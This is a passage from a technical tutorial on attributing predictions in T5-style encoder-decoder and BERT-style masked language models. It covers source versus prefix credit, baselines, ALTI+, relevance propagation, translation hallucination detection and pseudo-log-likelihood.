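| Only the prefix moves | none | 6 | $f(2,3) - f(2,0) = 6$ |

Each row satisfies completeness for its own change. Combining the last two rows is a mistake, because it gives a total of 12 for an output that changed by only 6. The joint path measures how much the source and the prefix each contributed to the prediction, compared with having neither. The second row measures how much the source contributed given this prefix, which is the right measure for finding the English word behind "gut", and the third measures how much the prefix contributed given this source.

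Rescaling the separate scores to percentages doesn't correct them. With $f = s \times p + p$ and the same values, the output is 9. The joint path gives 3 to the source and 6 to the prefix, so the source gets a third of the credit. The separate calculations give 6 and 9, so after rescaling the source would get 40%.

The excess in the separate calculations measures how much the effect of each input depends on the other. It equals $f(s,p) - f(0,p) - f(s,0) + f(0,0)$, which is 6 in both examples. For T5, an analyst can compute the same quantity with four forward passes: one with the actual input, one with the source at its baseline, one with the prefix at its baseline, and one with both at their baselines. If the result is near zero, the totals for the source and the prefix hardly depend on which calculation the analyst uses.

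Gradient times input also gives 6 and 6 for the product, so its scores can't serve as shares of the output here.

### Source-only maps in Inseq

For encoder-decoder models, Inseq's `attribute_target` option determines which of these calculations is used. It is off by default, so the prefix stays at its actual value and the output contains no prefix scores. When it is on, Inseq's *gradient attribution* module passes the source and prefix in a single call to Captum, the general attribution library behind most of Inseq's methods, so both inputs share one path. The module then splits the result into source and prefix scores.

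With integrated gradients, turning the option on can therefore change the source scores too, from 6 to 3 in the product example, so any report of the results should state whether the option was on.

Sarti and colleagues recommend including the prefix in most cases. In their example, Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, answers "yes" to "Does 3 + 3 equal 6?" and then ends its output. It stops there because of the "yes" in the prefix, which a source-only map can't show. Their Dutch translation with the wrong pronoun shows how the balance between source and prefix can shift over a sentence. The displayed prefix words receive 23% of the credit for "leraar", 22% for "verliest", 37% for "zijn" and 41% for "baan", while the share for the displayed source words falls from 57% for the first word to 45% for the last. These scores come from norms and don't quite add up to 100%, presumably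 because the table leaves out special tokens, so they show a tendency at most.

Source-only maps suit word alignment, which means finding the source word that each translated word corresponds to. Sarti and colleagues trace this use to work such as Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), which used gradients to align words in translation models. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017) had already changed the input to translation systems and observed the output to uncover biases. Both studies predate the T5 paper.

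Leaving out the prefix loses nothing when the explained token comes first. Sarti and colleagues used this case to study gender bias in Turkish-English translation. They put 49 occupations into the sentence "O bir ...", where "o" can mean "he", "she" or "it", and explained the English pronoun that opens the translation. The model chose "she" only 5 times. The researchers then compared the attribution of the occupation word with how far women's share of that occupation in US labour statistics is from one half. The rank correlation was 0.25 for plain gradients and 0.22 for gradient times input, but only 0.09, not statistically significant, for integrated gradients. They had raised the number of steps until the integration error fell below 0.05, so a coarse approximation probably didn't cause the low correlation. All the scores were unsigned norms, so they don't show whether an occupation raised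 or lowered the probability of the pronoun. The disagreement between the methods also doesn't show which one is more faithful.

### Choosing baselines for T5

A baseline should contain no information that bears on the prediction, but no choice is neutral. The documentation of Alibi, another explanation library, gives the example of a model that classifies photographs as day or night. If the baseline is a black image, dark pixels receive no attribution, even though darkness identifies a night scene. Similarly, a text token receives no attribution if its embedding equals the baseline.

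The usual candidates for a T5 baseline are a vector of zeros, the embedding of the padding token and the average embedding of the vocabulary. The mask token is an obvious candidate for BERT, but T5 has no equivalent. Its most similar tokens, the sentinels, each mark missing text for the decoder to generate, so a source full of sentinels changes the task.

A baseline of zeros causes a numerical problem in T5. Before each attention layer, T5 divides every state by its root mean square, adding $10^{-6}$ to the mean square to avoid division by zero. An embedding scaled to 1% of its size therefore looks almost the same to the first attention layer as the full embedding, and nearly all the change happens at the start of the path. For a state with a single coordinate of 1, scaled by $\alpha$, the normalized value is $\alpha / \sqrt{\alpha^2 + 10^{-6}}$. It rises from 0 to 0.995 by $\alpha = 0.01$,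 then barely changes. Summing the gradients at the midpoints of 50 equal steps, each multiplied by the step size, gives a change of only 0.02, when the true change is almost 1.

In a real T5, the residual connection also carries the embedding past each attention layer, so the loss should be smaller than in this example. Decoder-only models with the same kind of normalization and no position embeddings at the input, such as Llama, have the same problem. The analyst can place more steps near zero or use a non-zero baseline. The usual completeness check should reveal the loss, and Inseq can return the discrepancy as a "convergence delta".

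The source and the prefix don't need the same type of baseline, but the analyst has to report both baselines. Changing the prefix baseline can also change the source scores, because the source gradient depends on the prefix at every point on the path.

### Special tokens and positions in T5

In the Hugging Face version of T5, the decoder's start token is the padding token. Code that detects padding by token may therefore mask the start token by mistake, which leaves the decoder with no prefix tokens to attend to at the first output step. The start token has no content, so it should stay fixed. This happens automatically if the prefix baseline is the padding embedding, because the start token then equals its baseline.

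**Sentinels.** In the training example "Thank you (sentinel 1) me to your party (sentinel 2) week", T5 predicts "for" as the first missing word. To explain this prediction, we have to keep the source sentinels fixed, because without them the model has no gap to fill. The prefix, which is the start token and another copy of sentinel 1, also stays fixed. The eligible tokens are the ordinary words of the source, such as "Thank", "you" and "party". When the model predicts "inviting" at the next step, "for" is part of the prefix and can receive credit.

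A sentinel can still be the explained token. If the output is "(sentinel 1) for inviting (sentinel 2)", attributing the second sentinel explains why the model ended the first missing span after "inviting".

When a program processes several texts together, it fills up the shorter ones with padding tokens. The attention mask has to exclude these positions in the encoder and in cross-attention, at every point of the path. Setting their embeddings to zero doesn't exclude them, because other tokens can still attend to them. Running the same text with and without padding tests the mask. The padding should get a score of zero, and the other scores should match apart from rounding.

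**Shared embeddings.** T5's encoder and decoder use the same embedding table. If "is" occurs in both the source and the prefix, a gradient with respect to its row in the table merges the two occurrences, as it does for words repeated within the source. The original T5 also uses the table to compute the output logits. Separating these uses requires the gradient with respect to the vector looked up at each position. If the software uses one embedding module for both stacks, a hook on that module runs first for the encoder and then for the decoder, so a script that saves only the latest result loses the source embeddings. Inseq sets up a separate embedding layer for each stack.

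T5 represents position only in its self-attention layers, where it adds a learned number, the relative position bias, to each attention score before the softmax. The bias depends on how far apart the two tokens are. It stays the same along the whole path from the baseline to the input, so no token receives credit for its position. A baseline of zeros represents a text with the same number of positions and nothing in them. If the order of two words determines a translation, the attribution divides the resulting change between the words without showing that their order caused it.

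### Deleting source tokens and prefix tokens

Deletion needs no gradients or baselines, but it requires choosing how to remove the token. Cutting a source token out of the text changes the distances between the remaining tokens, which in T5 changes the position biases. In "That is not good", removing "not" also moves "good" one place closer to "is". Masking the position instead preserves these distances. The mask has to apply in the encoder as well as in cross-attention, because otherwise the states of the other source tokens still carry information from the masked token.

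Every encoder state can depend on every source token, so deleting source tokens requires rerunning both the encoder and the decoder. Changing the prefix does not affect the encoder's output, so the analyst can compute that output once and rerun only the decoder for each prefix deletion. Reusing the output is safe here because deletion does not use gradients.

Teacher forcing reduces the work further. One pass with a source token masked shows the effect on every output token, and one decoder pass with an output token replaced in the decoder's input shows the effect on all the tokens that follow. For a source of 13 tokens and an output of 12, including the end markers, a program that starts afresh for each output token needs 234 runs of the full model. With reuse, it needs 14 encoder runs and 25 decoder runs. The original text and each source token require one run of each, and the prefix requires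 the other 11 decoder runs.

The replacement belongs only in the decoder's input. If an analyst replaces "ist" to see its effect on "gut", the text to score must still be "Das ist gut". Hugging Face's T5 builds the decoder input from the target text if no decoder input is supplied, so editing the target changes both. The analyst has to supply the two separately.

Deletion scores for the source and the prefix can count a joint effect twice, as the separate calculations above can. They can also miss information that both inputs carry, for example when "Das ist" and the English "is" both make an adjective likely.

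Prefix deletion also creates unusual inputs, since decoders are rarely, if ever, trained on prefixes with a gap in the middle. Substituting a plausible word gives a cleaner comparison. In their Dutch translation, Sarti and colleagues replaced "leraar" (male teacher) in the prefix with the gender-neutral "leerkracht". The probability of the correct pronoun "haar" rose by 0.20, with the English source unchanged. This supports the idea that the mistranslation of "her" came partly from the earlier choice of "leraar". However, this is only one sentence, and the model assigned "leerkracht" a probability 0.23 lower than "leraar".

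### Which tools support encoder-decoder models

A tool that explains text generation may not support T5, because "generation" often means decoder-only models. For example, the attribution part of *Interpreto*, a newer library, accepts only models for sequence classification and left-to-right generation, although Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) list T5 and BART, another encoder-decoder model, among the architectures they tested. The package page for version 0.4.20, *Interpretability toolbox for LLMs*, gives the same two model types for attribution. Encoder-decoder generation and masked prediction work only in the library's other part, which looks for recurring patterns in recorded activations.

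| Tool | Token attribution for T5 | How it treats the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Inseq | yes | source scores by default, prefix scores as an option |
| Captum, general methods | yes, if the user writes a wrapper | several inputs can share one path |
| Captum, language model classes | no documented route for a separate source | prompt and output form one sequence |
| Interpreto | no | classification or left-to-right generation |

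Captum's general methods can handle a source and a prefix, as Inseq's use of them shows, but Captum's ready-made classes for language models are a poor fit. According to Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes*, they either generate the output one token at a time or join the input and the target into one sequence for a single pass. Joining them suits Llama 2, the model in the accompanying tutorial, but would put T5's output into the encoder. The two modes may also produce slightly different logits, according to the documentation, so an analyst should use one mode throughout a comparison.

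Inseq is the most direct way to apply these methods. Its package page for version 0.5.0, *Interpretability for Sequence Generation Models*, lists support for most encoder-decoder models in the Hugging Face library. The page also lists gradient methods, occlusion (a form of deletion), and LIME, which fits a simple model to the effects of many random deletions. For contrastive explanations, this version also offers a difference of logits, which avoids the problem Conti and colleagues found with differences of probabilities.

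Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2024) claim in *Democratizing Advanced Attribution Analyses of Generative Language Models with the Inseq Toolkit* that version 0.6.0 of Inseq supports all encoder-decoder models. This version can also align an original output with an alternative of a different length, which helps when the two words in a contrast have different numbers of tokens. It is still worth checking that a newly released model gives the same logits when fed embeddings directly as when fed token IDs. Some translation models multiply their embeddings by a constant first, and if a wrapper omits this step, its attributions explain a different prediction from the model's own.

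## Tracing contributions through cross-attention

When T5 predicts "gut", every attention head in every decoder layer computes a cross-attention weight for each source position. The model computes these weights anyway, so plotting them takes almost no extra compute. The plot seems to match the German words to the English ones, but the weights leave out much of the computation between the source words and the prediction.

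Cross-attention weights apply to encoder states, which already combine information from several words. In the two translation models that Ferrando and colleagues examined, on average less than half of a final encoder state's content came from the token at its own position.

The weights also don't reflect the size of the vectors they multiply. Cross-attention multiplies each encoder state by a learned matrix to get a value vector, then adds up the value vectors in proportion to the weights. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) found that most heads in the translation model NLLB-200 put about 75% of their weight on the source's end-of-sentence token, whose encoder state was roughly ten times smaller than the others. Suppose that token's value vector has length 0.1 and a word's has length 1. With a weight of 0.75, the end-of-sentence token adds a vector of length 0.075, which is shorter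 than the vector of length 0.25 added by the word with a weight of 0.25.

Finally, a residual connection adds the output of cross-attention to the decoder's state, which carries information about the prefix. The attention weights on the source sum to one whether that output dominates the result or hardly changes it, so they can't show how much the prediction depends on the prefix.

### ALTI+ step by step

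Ferrando and colleagues' method, ALTI+, accounts for all of this. It extends ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions) to encoder-decoder models. It builds on attention rollout, which multiplies attention matrices across layers, but replaces the attention weights with contributions computed from the vectors.

Let $e_j$ be the final encoder state at source position $j$, and $r$ the decoder state just before cross-attention. The output of the cross-attention step is

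$$y = \mathrm{LN}\Big(r + b + \sum_j \sum_h \alpha_j^h W_O^h W_V^h e_j\Big),$$

where $\alpha_j^h$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to state $j$, $W_V^h$ and $W_O^h$ are the head's learned matrices, $b$ is a bias and LN is layer normalization. Normalization divides by the standard deviation of the whole sum. With that number fixed at its actual value, the operation applies to each term separately, so the output splits into one vector per encoder state, one vector for the residual and a constant:

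$$y = \sum_j T(e_j) + T(r) + \epsilon .$$

ALTI+ scores each vector by how close it is to the output $y$. The score is $\max(0, \lVert y \rVert_1 - d)$, where $\lVert y \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the output's coordinates and $d$ is the sum of the absolute differences between the vector's coordinates and the output's. Dividing each score by the total of all scores turns it into a share.

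Suppose the output is $(4, 2)$, so $\lVert y \rVert_1 = 6$. The first encoder state contributes $(5, 1)$, the second $(-2, 0)$ and the residual $(1, 1)$. Their distances from the output are 2, 8 and 4, which gives scores of 4, 0 and 2 and shares of 67%, 0% and 33%. The second state lowered the output's first coordinate by 2, but because ALTI+ has no negative scores, its share is the same as if it had contributed nothing.

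The full calculation has five steps:

1. Compute the shares in each encoder layer in the same way and multiply the matrices of all layers. Each row of the resulting matrix $E$ gives the share of every source token in one final encoder state.
2. In each decoder layer $l$, compute the cross-attention shares of the encoder states, $S_l$, and of the residual.
3. Decompose the layer's self-attention as well, and use those shares to divide the residual's share among the prefix positions. The result is $P_l$.
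4. Multiply $S_l$ by $E$ to convert shares of encoder states into shares of source tokens.
5. Combine the decoder layers from the bottom up, starting with $R_1 = S_1 E$:

$$R_l = P_l R_{l-1} + S_l E .$$

The term $P_l R_{l-1}$ credits the source for information that lower decoder layers have already absorbed. The product $P_L \cdots P_1$ over all $L$ decoder layers gives the prefix tokens' own shares.

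Consider a source of two tokens, a prefix of one token and a decoder with two layers. The encoder matrix is

$$E = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix},$$

so the first encoder state consists of 70% of the first source token and 30% of the second. Decoder layer 1 gives 0.4 and 0.2 to the two encoder states and 0.4 to the prefix. Layer 2 gives 0.5 and 0.1 to the encoder states and 0.4 to the prefix position.

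In layer 1, the first source token has a score of $0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.32$ and the second has a score of $0.4 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.28$. The same conversion for layer 2 gives 0.37 and 0.23. Layer 2 also takes 0.4 of its content from the output of layer 1, so the final source scores are $0.4 \times 0.32 + 0.37 = 0.498$ and $0.4 \times 0.28 + 0.23 = 0.342$. The final prefix score is $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$.

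| Calculation | First source token | Second source token | Prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 shares, read as if encoder states were words | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Layer 2 shares, traced through the encoder | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Both decoder layers, traced through the encoder | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.16 |

The last layer's ratio of 5 to 1 between the source tokens falls to about 1.5 to 1, almost entirely because the encoder mixes information between them. The prefix share is lower because 60% of what decoder layer 2 received from the prefix position was source information from layer 1.

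With a longer prefix, the calculation needs the shares at every decoder position. When the model predicts "gut", it can use source information stored in the decoder state at "Das", and ALTI+ attributes that contribution to the source. It doesn't count the source's influence on the model's earlier choice of "Das". The Dutch translation has the same kind of indirect route, from "teacher" through "leraar" to "zijn".

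The prefix share also shrinks with depth. If the prefix positions receive 0.8 in every decoder layer, the prefix tokens' share is 26% after 6 layers and 7% after 12. This makes it hard to compare source shares between models with different numbers of layers.

The normalization formula needs a small change for T5, which normalizes a state before attention and adds the attention output to the unnormalized state. The residual therefore enters the sum unchanged, the sum is not normalized, and distances are measured to the unnormalized output. In self-attention, each state's term includes the scaling that normalization applies to that state.

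Like rollout, ALTI+ leaves out the feed-forward layers. Ferrando and colleagues also point out that it stops at the last decoder state, before the layer that computes the logits, so it can't explain "gut" and "schön" separately or contrast the two. Adding gradients can tie such scores to a particular output. According to Ferrando and colleagues, Chefer, Gur and Wolf combined rollout with gradient information in two computer vision papers in 2021, one of them on encoder-decoder models.

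### Word alignment and the end-of-sentence token

Ferrando and colleagues compared the cross-attention shares with word alignments that people had made for 508 German-English sentence pairs. They used the fifth of six decoder layers, because earlier work had found that the second-to-last layer aligns words best. The alignment error rate measures disagreement with the human links, so lower is better. The figures are means over five training runs, with standard deviations:

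| Score for each encoder state | Alignment error rate |
|---|---|
| Attention weight | 47.7 ± 1.7 |
| Length of the weighted value vector | 41.4 ± 1.4 |
| Length, with normalization and residual included | 42.5 ± 0.8 |
| ALTI+ share | 38.8 ± 1.3 |

Accounting for vector size brings most of the improvement, and measuring closeness to the output adds a little more. The comparison tests only step 2 of the procedure, not the scores traced back through the encoder. Agreement with human alignments is also evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

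Much of the error in the raw weights comes from the end-of-sentence token, which receives a lot of attention but has an ALTI+ share close to zero. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) had earlier found that the value vectors of this token and of the final punctuation mark are almost zero. Attention to these tokens rose when the model predicted words that depend heavily on the prefix, such as particles or the last piece of a split word.

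This suggests that the model uses the end-of-sentence token to skip the source. Attention weights sum to one, so a head with nothing to add from the source can place its weight on this token's near-zero vector, which leaves the prefix information in the residual nearly unchanged. As support, Ferrando and colleagues report that attention to this token correlates highly with the residual's share in almost every layer. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because moving weight to a near-zero vector lowers the source's contribution and so raises the residual's share, whatever the reason for the move. The correlation confirms this effect, but the earlier finding about particles and word endings is better evidence that the model skips the source when its prediction depends on the prefix.

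In the multilingual model M2M-100, ALTI+ also measured a much lower source share for translation from English into Zulu or Xhosa than into French or Spanish. There was no similar drop for translation from Zulu or Xhosa into English. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that a prefix in a language with little training data makes the source more likely to lose influence on the translation, but they call for further research.

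### Relevance propagation through the decoder and encoder

Relevance propagation can also divide a prediction between source and prefix, starting from a particular logit. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2020) extended the method to encoder-decoder Transformers. Relevance first moves down through the decoder, and in every layer some of it passes through cross-attention to the encoder's final states. The encoder layers then distribute this accumulated relevance among the source tokens.

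Suppose a prediction starts with a relevance of 1 and the decoder has two layers. The upper layer passes 0.3 to the encoder and 0.7 to the lower layer. The lower layer passes half of that 0.7 to the encoder and the other half to the prefix tokens. The encoder therefore receives 0.65 in total, and the prefix tokens receive 0.35. The relevance in the decoder shrinks from layer to layer, but the total over source and prefix stays at 1.

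Voita and colleagues count only positive contributions when they pass relevance from a unit to its inputs. In the earlier example, two inputs contributed 4 and −1 to a unit with relevance 6 and received 8 and −2. Under this rule, they receive 6 and 0. All scores are therefore zero or positive, and their sums can serve as percentages, but they no longer show evidence against the prediction. Voita and colleagues chose the rule after looking at plots, because giving equal weight to negative contributions did not produce reasonable patterns.

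The softmax in the attention layers needs a different treatment, since its output is not a simple sum of its inputs. Voita and colleagues approximate it with gradient times input and divide the value of the function at zero equally among the inputs:

$$z_i = \frac{1}{n} f(0) + x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} .$$

This method uses the same approximation for normalization and residual connections. Unlike ALTI+, which treats the attention weights as given, it can credit a token for its influence on those weights.

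Voita and colleagues used English-French models and averaged results over 1,000 sentence pairs, in which all sources had the same length and so did all translations. They always explained the model's most probable next token, even when the prefix came from a reference translation. With the model trained on 1 million sentence pairs, the source share fell as the translation grew longer, and it dropped sharply for the end-of-sentence token. They suggest that a longer prefix leaves less doubt about which source words to translate next but requires more attention to fluency. However, a longer prefix also has more tokens that can receive relevance, and the measurement can't distinguish this explanation from theirs.

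The source share of the first output token depends on whether the start marker counts as part of the prefix. Voita and colleagues set this share to 1 because the prefix contains no words yet. ALTI+ counts the start marker, so its source share can be lower. If the single prefix token in the worked example is the start marker, the source share is 0.84.

The source share also depended on the type of prefix. It was higher when the prefix was the model's own translation than when it was a reference translation. When the prefix came from an unrelated French sentence, the share fell sharply at all positions, even after a single unrelated token. The relevance was also spread more evenly over the source tokens, which suggests the model was no longer following particular source words.

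Voita and colleagues also found that models trained on up to 30 million sentence pairs relied more on the source than the model trained on 1 million, and concentrated their relevance on fewer source tokens. Replacing 10% of the target words with random ones during training also raised the source share. Replacing 10% of the source words instead lowered it when the models were given unrelated prefixes. Minimum risk training, in which the model learns from its own complete translations instead of from correct prefixes, gave the highest source share with unrelated prefixes. This fits the idea that teacher forcing teaches a model to rely too heavily on its prefix.

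During training, the source share fell, then rose, and then changed only slowly. The distribution of relevance over tokens was close to its final form after about 20,000 batches.

One of Voita and colleagues' results seems to contradict the ALTI+ results. In their model, the source's end-of-sentence token received more relevance than any other source position, whereas ALTI+ gave it a near-zero share in cross-attention. The difference may come from the methods, since only relevance propagation can assign relevance to a token for attracting attention. The ALTI+ figure also measures the contribution of the encoder state at the end-of-sentence position, not that of the input token. Because the two studies used different models and language pairs, a fair comparison would need both methods on the same model.

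### Can a low source share reveal hallucinations?

In machine translation, a hallucination is a translation that is partly or wholly unrelated to the source. If the model has stopped using the source, the source share should be low. Ferrando and colleagues tested this by inserting an unknown-word token into the prefix. They kept the cases where the translation resembled the reference before the insertion but not after, and in these the source share fell. However, both this test and the one with unrelated prefixes changed the prefix, and an unusual prefix may lower the source share by itself.

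In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) studied hallucinations that a model had produced without interference. They used 3,415 German-English translations, including 323 hallucinations, that earlier researchers had selected as suspicious and had professionals annotate. For each translation, they averaged the ALTI+ source share over all output tokens and compared it with the tokens' average log-probability.

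The *HalOmi* study repeated the comparison on 18 translation directions, with 144 to 197 annotated translations each. It also included hallucinations that the researchers had provoked by multiplying the output of every cross-attention layer by 0.3. In the table, 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking:

| Hallucinations to detect | Low source share | Low log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| German-English, all types | 0.85 | 0.83 |
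| German-English, fully unrelated to the source | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 18 directions, natural | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| 18 directions, provoked | 0.83 | 0.72 |

The source share worked best at detecting German-English translations unrelated to the source. With a threshold that caught 90% of them, 67% of the flagged translations were correctly flagged, compared with 31% for log-probability. Over all types of hallucination, the figures were 12.5% for the source share and 13.9% for log-probability. Dale and colleagues attribute the source share's drop to averaging, because a translation with only a few invented words can still have a high average source share. Hallucinations are also much rarer in ordinary use than in this selected dataset, so a much larger proportion of flagged translations would be false alarms.

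On the 18 directions, log-probability was a better signal of natural hallucinations than the source share. The source share was better only for provoked hallucinations, and provoking them by scaling down cross-attention is almost guaranteed to favour it, because this directly reduces what the source contributes. Dale and colleagues warn that results from provoked hallucinations probably don't carry over to natural ones.

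The scores for individual tokens were more useful. In the *HalOmi* study, ALTI+ contributions were better than log-probability at finding single invented words. To find omissions, the study reversed the calculation to measure how much the translation used each source token. This scored 0.77 at detecting translations with missing content, compared with 0.56 for log-probability. A detector that looked for unusual cross-attention patterns scored only 0.53 on hallucinations, and ignoring the end-of-sentence token didn't help.

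Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) got a different result for hallucinations using relevance propagation in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*. They misspelled or capitalized source words, or inserted a token at the start of the source, and let the model generate its own prefix. They collected 2,200 English-Chinese cases in which the translation became completely different. The source share in these hallucinations was about 0.1 higher than in the original translations. The end-of-sentence token received 10.8% of the source relevance in the hallucinations and 11.2% in the originals, so heavy use of this token wasn't a warning sign either.

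The pattern over time did change. In a normal translation, the relevance moves from one source word to another as the output advances. In the hallucinations, it stayed on nearly the same few source tokens, often at the beginning of the sentence. Xu and colleagues measure this with the cosine similarity between the source scores at neighbouring output steps or groups of steps. For two source tokens, a change from $(0.9, 0.1)$ to $(0.1, 0.9)$ gives a similarity of 0.22, while a change to $(0.8, 0.2)$ gives 0.99.

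They trained a small classifier on such features, using only the provoked hallucinations, and tested it on 831 natural translations. On the same scale as above, it scored 0.91 for German-English and 0.97 for English-Chinese. Its scores fell to 0.77 and 0.80 without the similarity features, and to 0.70 and 0.69 with attention weights in place of relevance. Training on provoked hallucinations did help detect natural ones here. Log-probability, the most reliable internal signal in the *HalOmi* study, was no better than chance on these translations.

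A low source share is therefore a reason to check a translation, but a high one doesn't show that the translation is faithful, because the model can draw heavily on the wrong part of the source.

The source share can also help choose a better translation. Dale and colleagues generated ten alternative translations for each of 200 sentences and kept the one with the highest source share. Of the original translations, 55% were hallucinations. According to human annotators, the procedure reduced the hallucination rate by a factor of 2.5 to 3. Selection by a separate quality-estimation model reduced it about as much and left fewer errors of other kinds.

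### Cross-attention compared with saliency in speech models

Speech recognition relies on cross-attention more directly than text translation does, for example to estimate when a speaker said each word. *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (Papi, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) tests how well cross-attention weights match an attribution that doesn't use them. The three encoder-decoder models tested have 125 million to 878 million parameters. They transcribe English or Italian speech, and two also translate between the languages.

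Papi and colleagues used a map from SPES, a deletion method for speech, as their reference. SPES groups regions of the spectrogram, which shows sound energy over time and frequency, and sets random groups to zero 20,000 times. Each time, it records how much the next-token distribution changes, with the prefix held fixed. They made a second map by setting random encoder states to zero instead, and computed the correlation of each map with the cross-attention weights.

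Averaged over heads and layers, the cross-attention weights correlated with the input map at 0.49 to 0.63, depending on the model and task. Their correlation with the map of encoder states was higher, at 0.52 to 0.75. This is expected, because cross-attention works on encoder states, and the encoder has already mixed information across input tokens. The size of the gap is less informative, since the two maps also differ in how they remove information.

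Papi and colleagues read these correlations as percentages and conclude that cross-attention captures about 50% of input relevance. But a correlation measures how closely two patterns follow a straight line, not a share of relevance, and a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to 25% of the variance. The "half" in the paper's title is best understood as a moderate correlation. The correlation also depended on how they summarized the spectrogram. For the smallest model, it was 0.57 when they took the highest score in each time window and 0.46 when they took the average.

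A deletion test supports the conclusion without this problem. Papi and colleagues removed the highest-scoring time frames first and measured how quickly the transcription deteriorated. Faster deterioration gives a higher score on this test. Cross-attention scored 41.2. The SPES map scored 52.9 when reduced to the same time resolution, and 91.3 when it also distinguished frequencies. The fair comparison is between 41.2 and 52.9, because cross-attention has no information about frequency. Even there, SPES has some advantage because it is itself a deletion method.

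The correlation with the input map depended heavily on the choice of heads and layers. In the smallest model, it was 0.11 for the first decoder layer, 0.59 for the last, and 0.52 for the best single head. Papi and colleagues therefore advise against the common practice of estimating word timings from a single head or layer, and recommend averaging instead. The main attraction of cross-attention is still its speed. Transcribing the test set with the smallest model and saving the weights took about two and a half minutes on one GPU, while the SPES maps took about 27 hours.

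## Attribution in masked language models

To explain how BERT predicts the masked word "dog" in "my dog is hairy", the analyst has to decide which positions to mask and what to substitute for an absent word. The analyst doesn't have to divide credit between a source and a prefix.

### The procedure for one blank

With integrated gradients, the steps for "dog" are:

1. Replace "dog" with the mask token.
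2. Take the logit of "dog" at the blank's own position as the explained score $F$. To explain why the model prefers "dog" to "cat", subtract the logit of "cat" at the same position.
3. Choose a baseline for "my", "is" and "hairy". The mask token and the special tokens at both ends get their actual embeddings as baselines, which keeps them fixed.
4. Move the three words together from their baselines to their actual embeddings and compute one score per word, as for T5. The scores should sum to the change in $F$.

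BERT adds position embeddings at its input, so only the token embeddings should vary along the path. If the position embeddings also go to zero, each word's attribution also includes the effect of its position, and the baseline contains no information about word order.

The test for decoders is that later tokens must have a gradient of exactly zero, but here "hairy" comes after the blank and should normally have a nonzero gradient. If every word to the right of the blank has a gradient of zero, the software has probably applied a causal mask by mistake.

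Explaining every word of a text takes more computation in BERT than in a decoder. For 12 output tokens and 50 steps, a decoder needs 50 forward passes, while BERT needs 600 because each masked word requires a different input. Masking all 12 words at once would produce 12 predictions in one pass, but there would be no visible words to base them on.

Deletion is a simpler method, in which the analyst replaces "hairy" with a second mask token and records how far the score of "dog" falls at the first mask. BERT's pretraining regularly masked several tokens in one passage, so this input is less unusual for BERT than a prefix with a gap is for T5.

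### Why the position has to be masked

BERT also returns a distribution at unmasked positions, so a script can read the logit of "dog" without masking anything. But the model can then copy the word from its input. Training encourages this because, of the positions selected for prediction but left unmasked, half keep the original word and half get a random one.

Suppose the other words give "dog" a probability of 0.001 and the vocabulary has 30,000 tokens. At these unmasked positions, an original word is "dog" with probability 0.001, and a random replacement is "dog" with probability of about 0.000033. A model that had learned these frequencies perfectly would therefore give "dog" a probability of $0.001/(0.001 + 0.000033)$, or 97%, whenever it saw "dog" there, compared with 0.1% from the context alone.

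An attribution at the unmasked position would probably assign most of the score to "dog" itself. Holding "dog" fixed removes its score, but the scores of the context words then reflect how they affect the model's prediction of a word that is already in the input. Those scores may be useful for studying how a model detects typing errors, but they don't show which words would have led the model to predict "dog" if it had been masked.

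Predictions at unmasked positions still contain some information from the context. *Masked Language Model Scoring* (Salazar, Liang and colleagues, 2019) used BERT to choose among 100 candidate transcripts of each recording. On clear recordings, the speech recognizer alone got 7.17% of words wrong. Choosing by BERT's scores reduced this to 4.37% when each word was masked in turn, and to 5.79% when no words were masked. Salazar and colleagues think the unmasked scores work at all because 20% of BERT's training predictions are at positions without a mask token.

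### Classifiers built on a masked model

A masked language model fine-tuned as a classifier scores classes instead of filling a blank. Fine-tuning usually adds a layer that turns the final state of the special start token into one logit per class. For a film review, the explained score might be the logit of "positive" minus the logit of "negative", and every word of the review can receive an attribution. The attribution shows which words moved the classifier towards "positive", whereas an attribution for a blank shows which words made a particular word likely to fill it. Fine-tuning also usually changes the weights in all layers, so the two explanations describe different models.

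Researchers can keep the original output layer by adding a sentence such as "The film was (blank)." to the review and explaining the logit of "great" minus the logit of "terrible". This also makes a comparison with T5 fairer, because both models then choose a word from their vocabulary.

Most published tests of attribution methods on BERT use fine-tuned classifiers. Their results may not hold for masked-token prediction, particularly where the mask token matters, because that token appears in pretraining but not in ordinary fine-tuning.

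### Whole sentences

The usual way to score a whole sentence with BERT is the pseudo-log-likelihood, which masks each of the $n$ tokens in turn and adds up the log-probabilities of the original tokens:

$$\mathrm{PLL}(w) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(w_t \mid w_{\setminus t}),$$

where $w_{\setminus t}$ is the sentence with only token $t$ masked. This takes $n$ forward passes.

The pseudo-log-likelihood of a sentence differs from its log-probability, as Salazar and colleagues illustrate with "San Francisco". GPT-2 assigns a log-probability of −7.749 to "San" and −0.944 to "Francisco" given "San", for a total of −8.693. RoBERTa assigns −0.006 to "San" given "Francisco" and −1.000 to "Francisco" given "San", for a total of −1.006. The name is rare, but each word is easy to predict from the other. A pseudo-log-likelihood therefore measures how well the words of a sentence fit together more than how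 often the sentence occurs.

The credit of token $i$ over a whole sentence is $a_i = \sum_{t \neq i} a_i^{(t)}$, where $a_i^{(t)}$ is its credit when token $t$ is masked. Two words can both score highly only because each helps predict the other, as "San" and "Francisco" do. The full table of $a_i^{(t)}$, with one row per masked token, shows such pairs.

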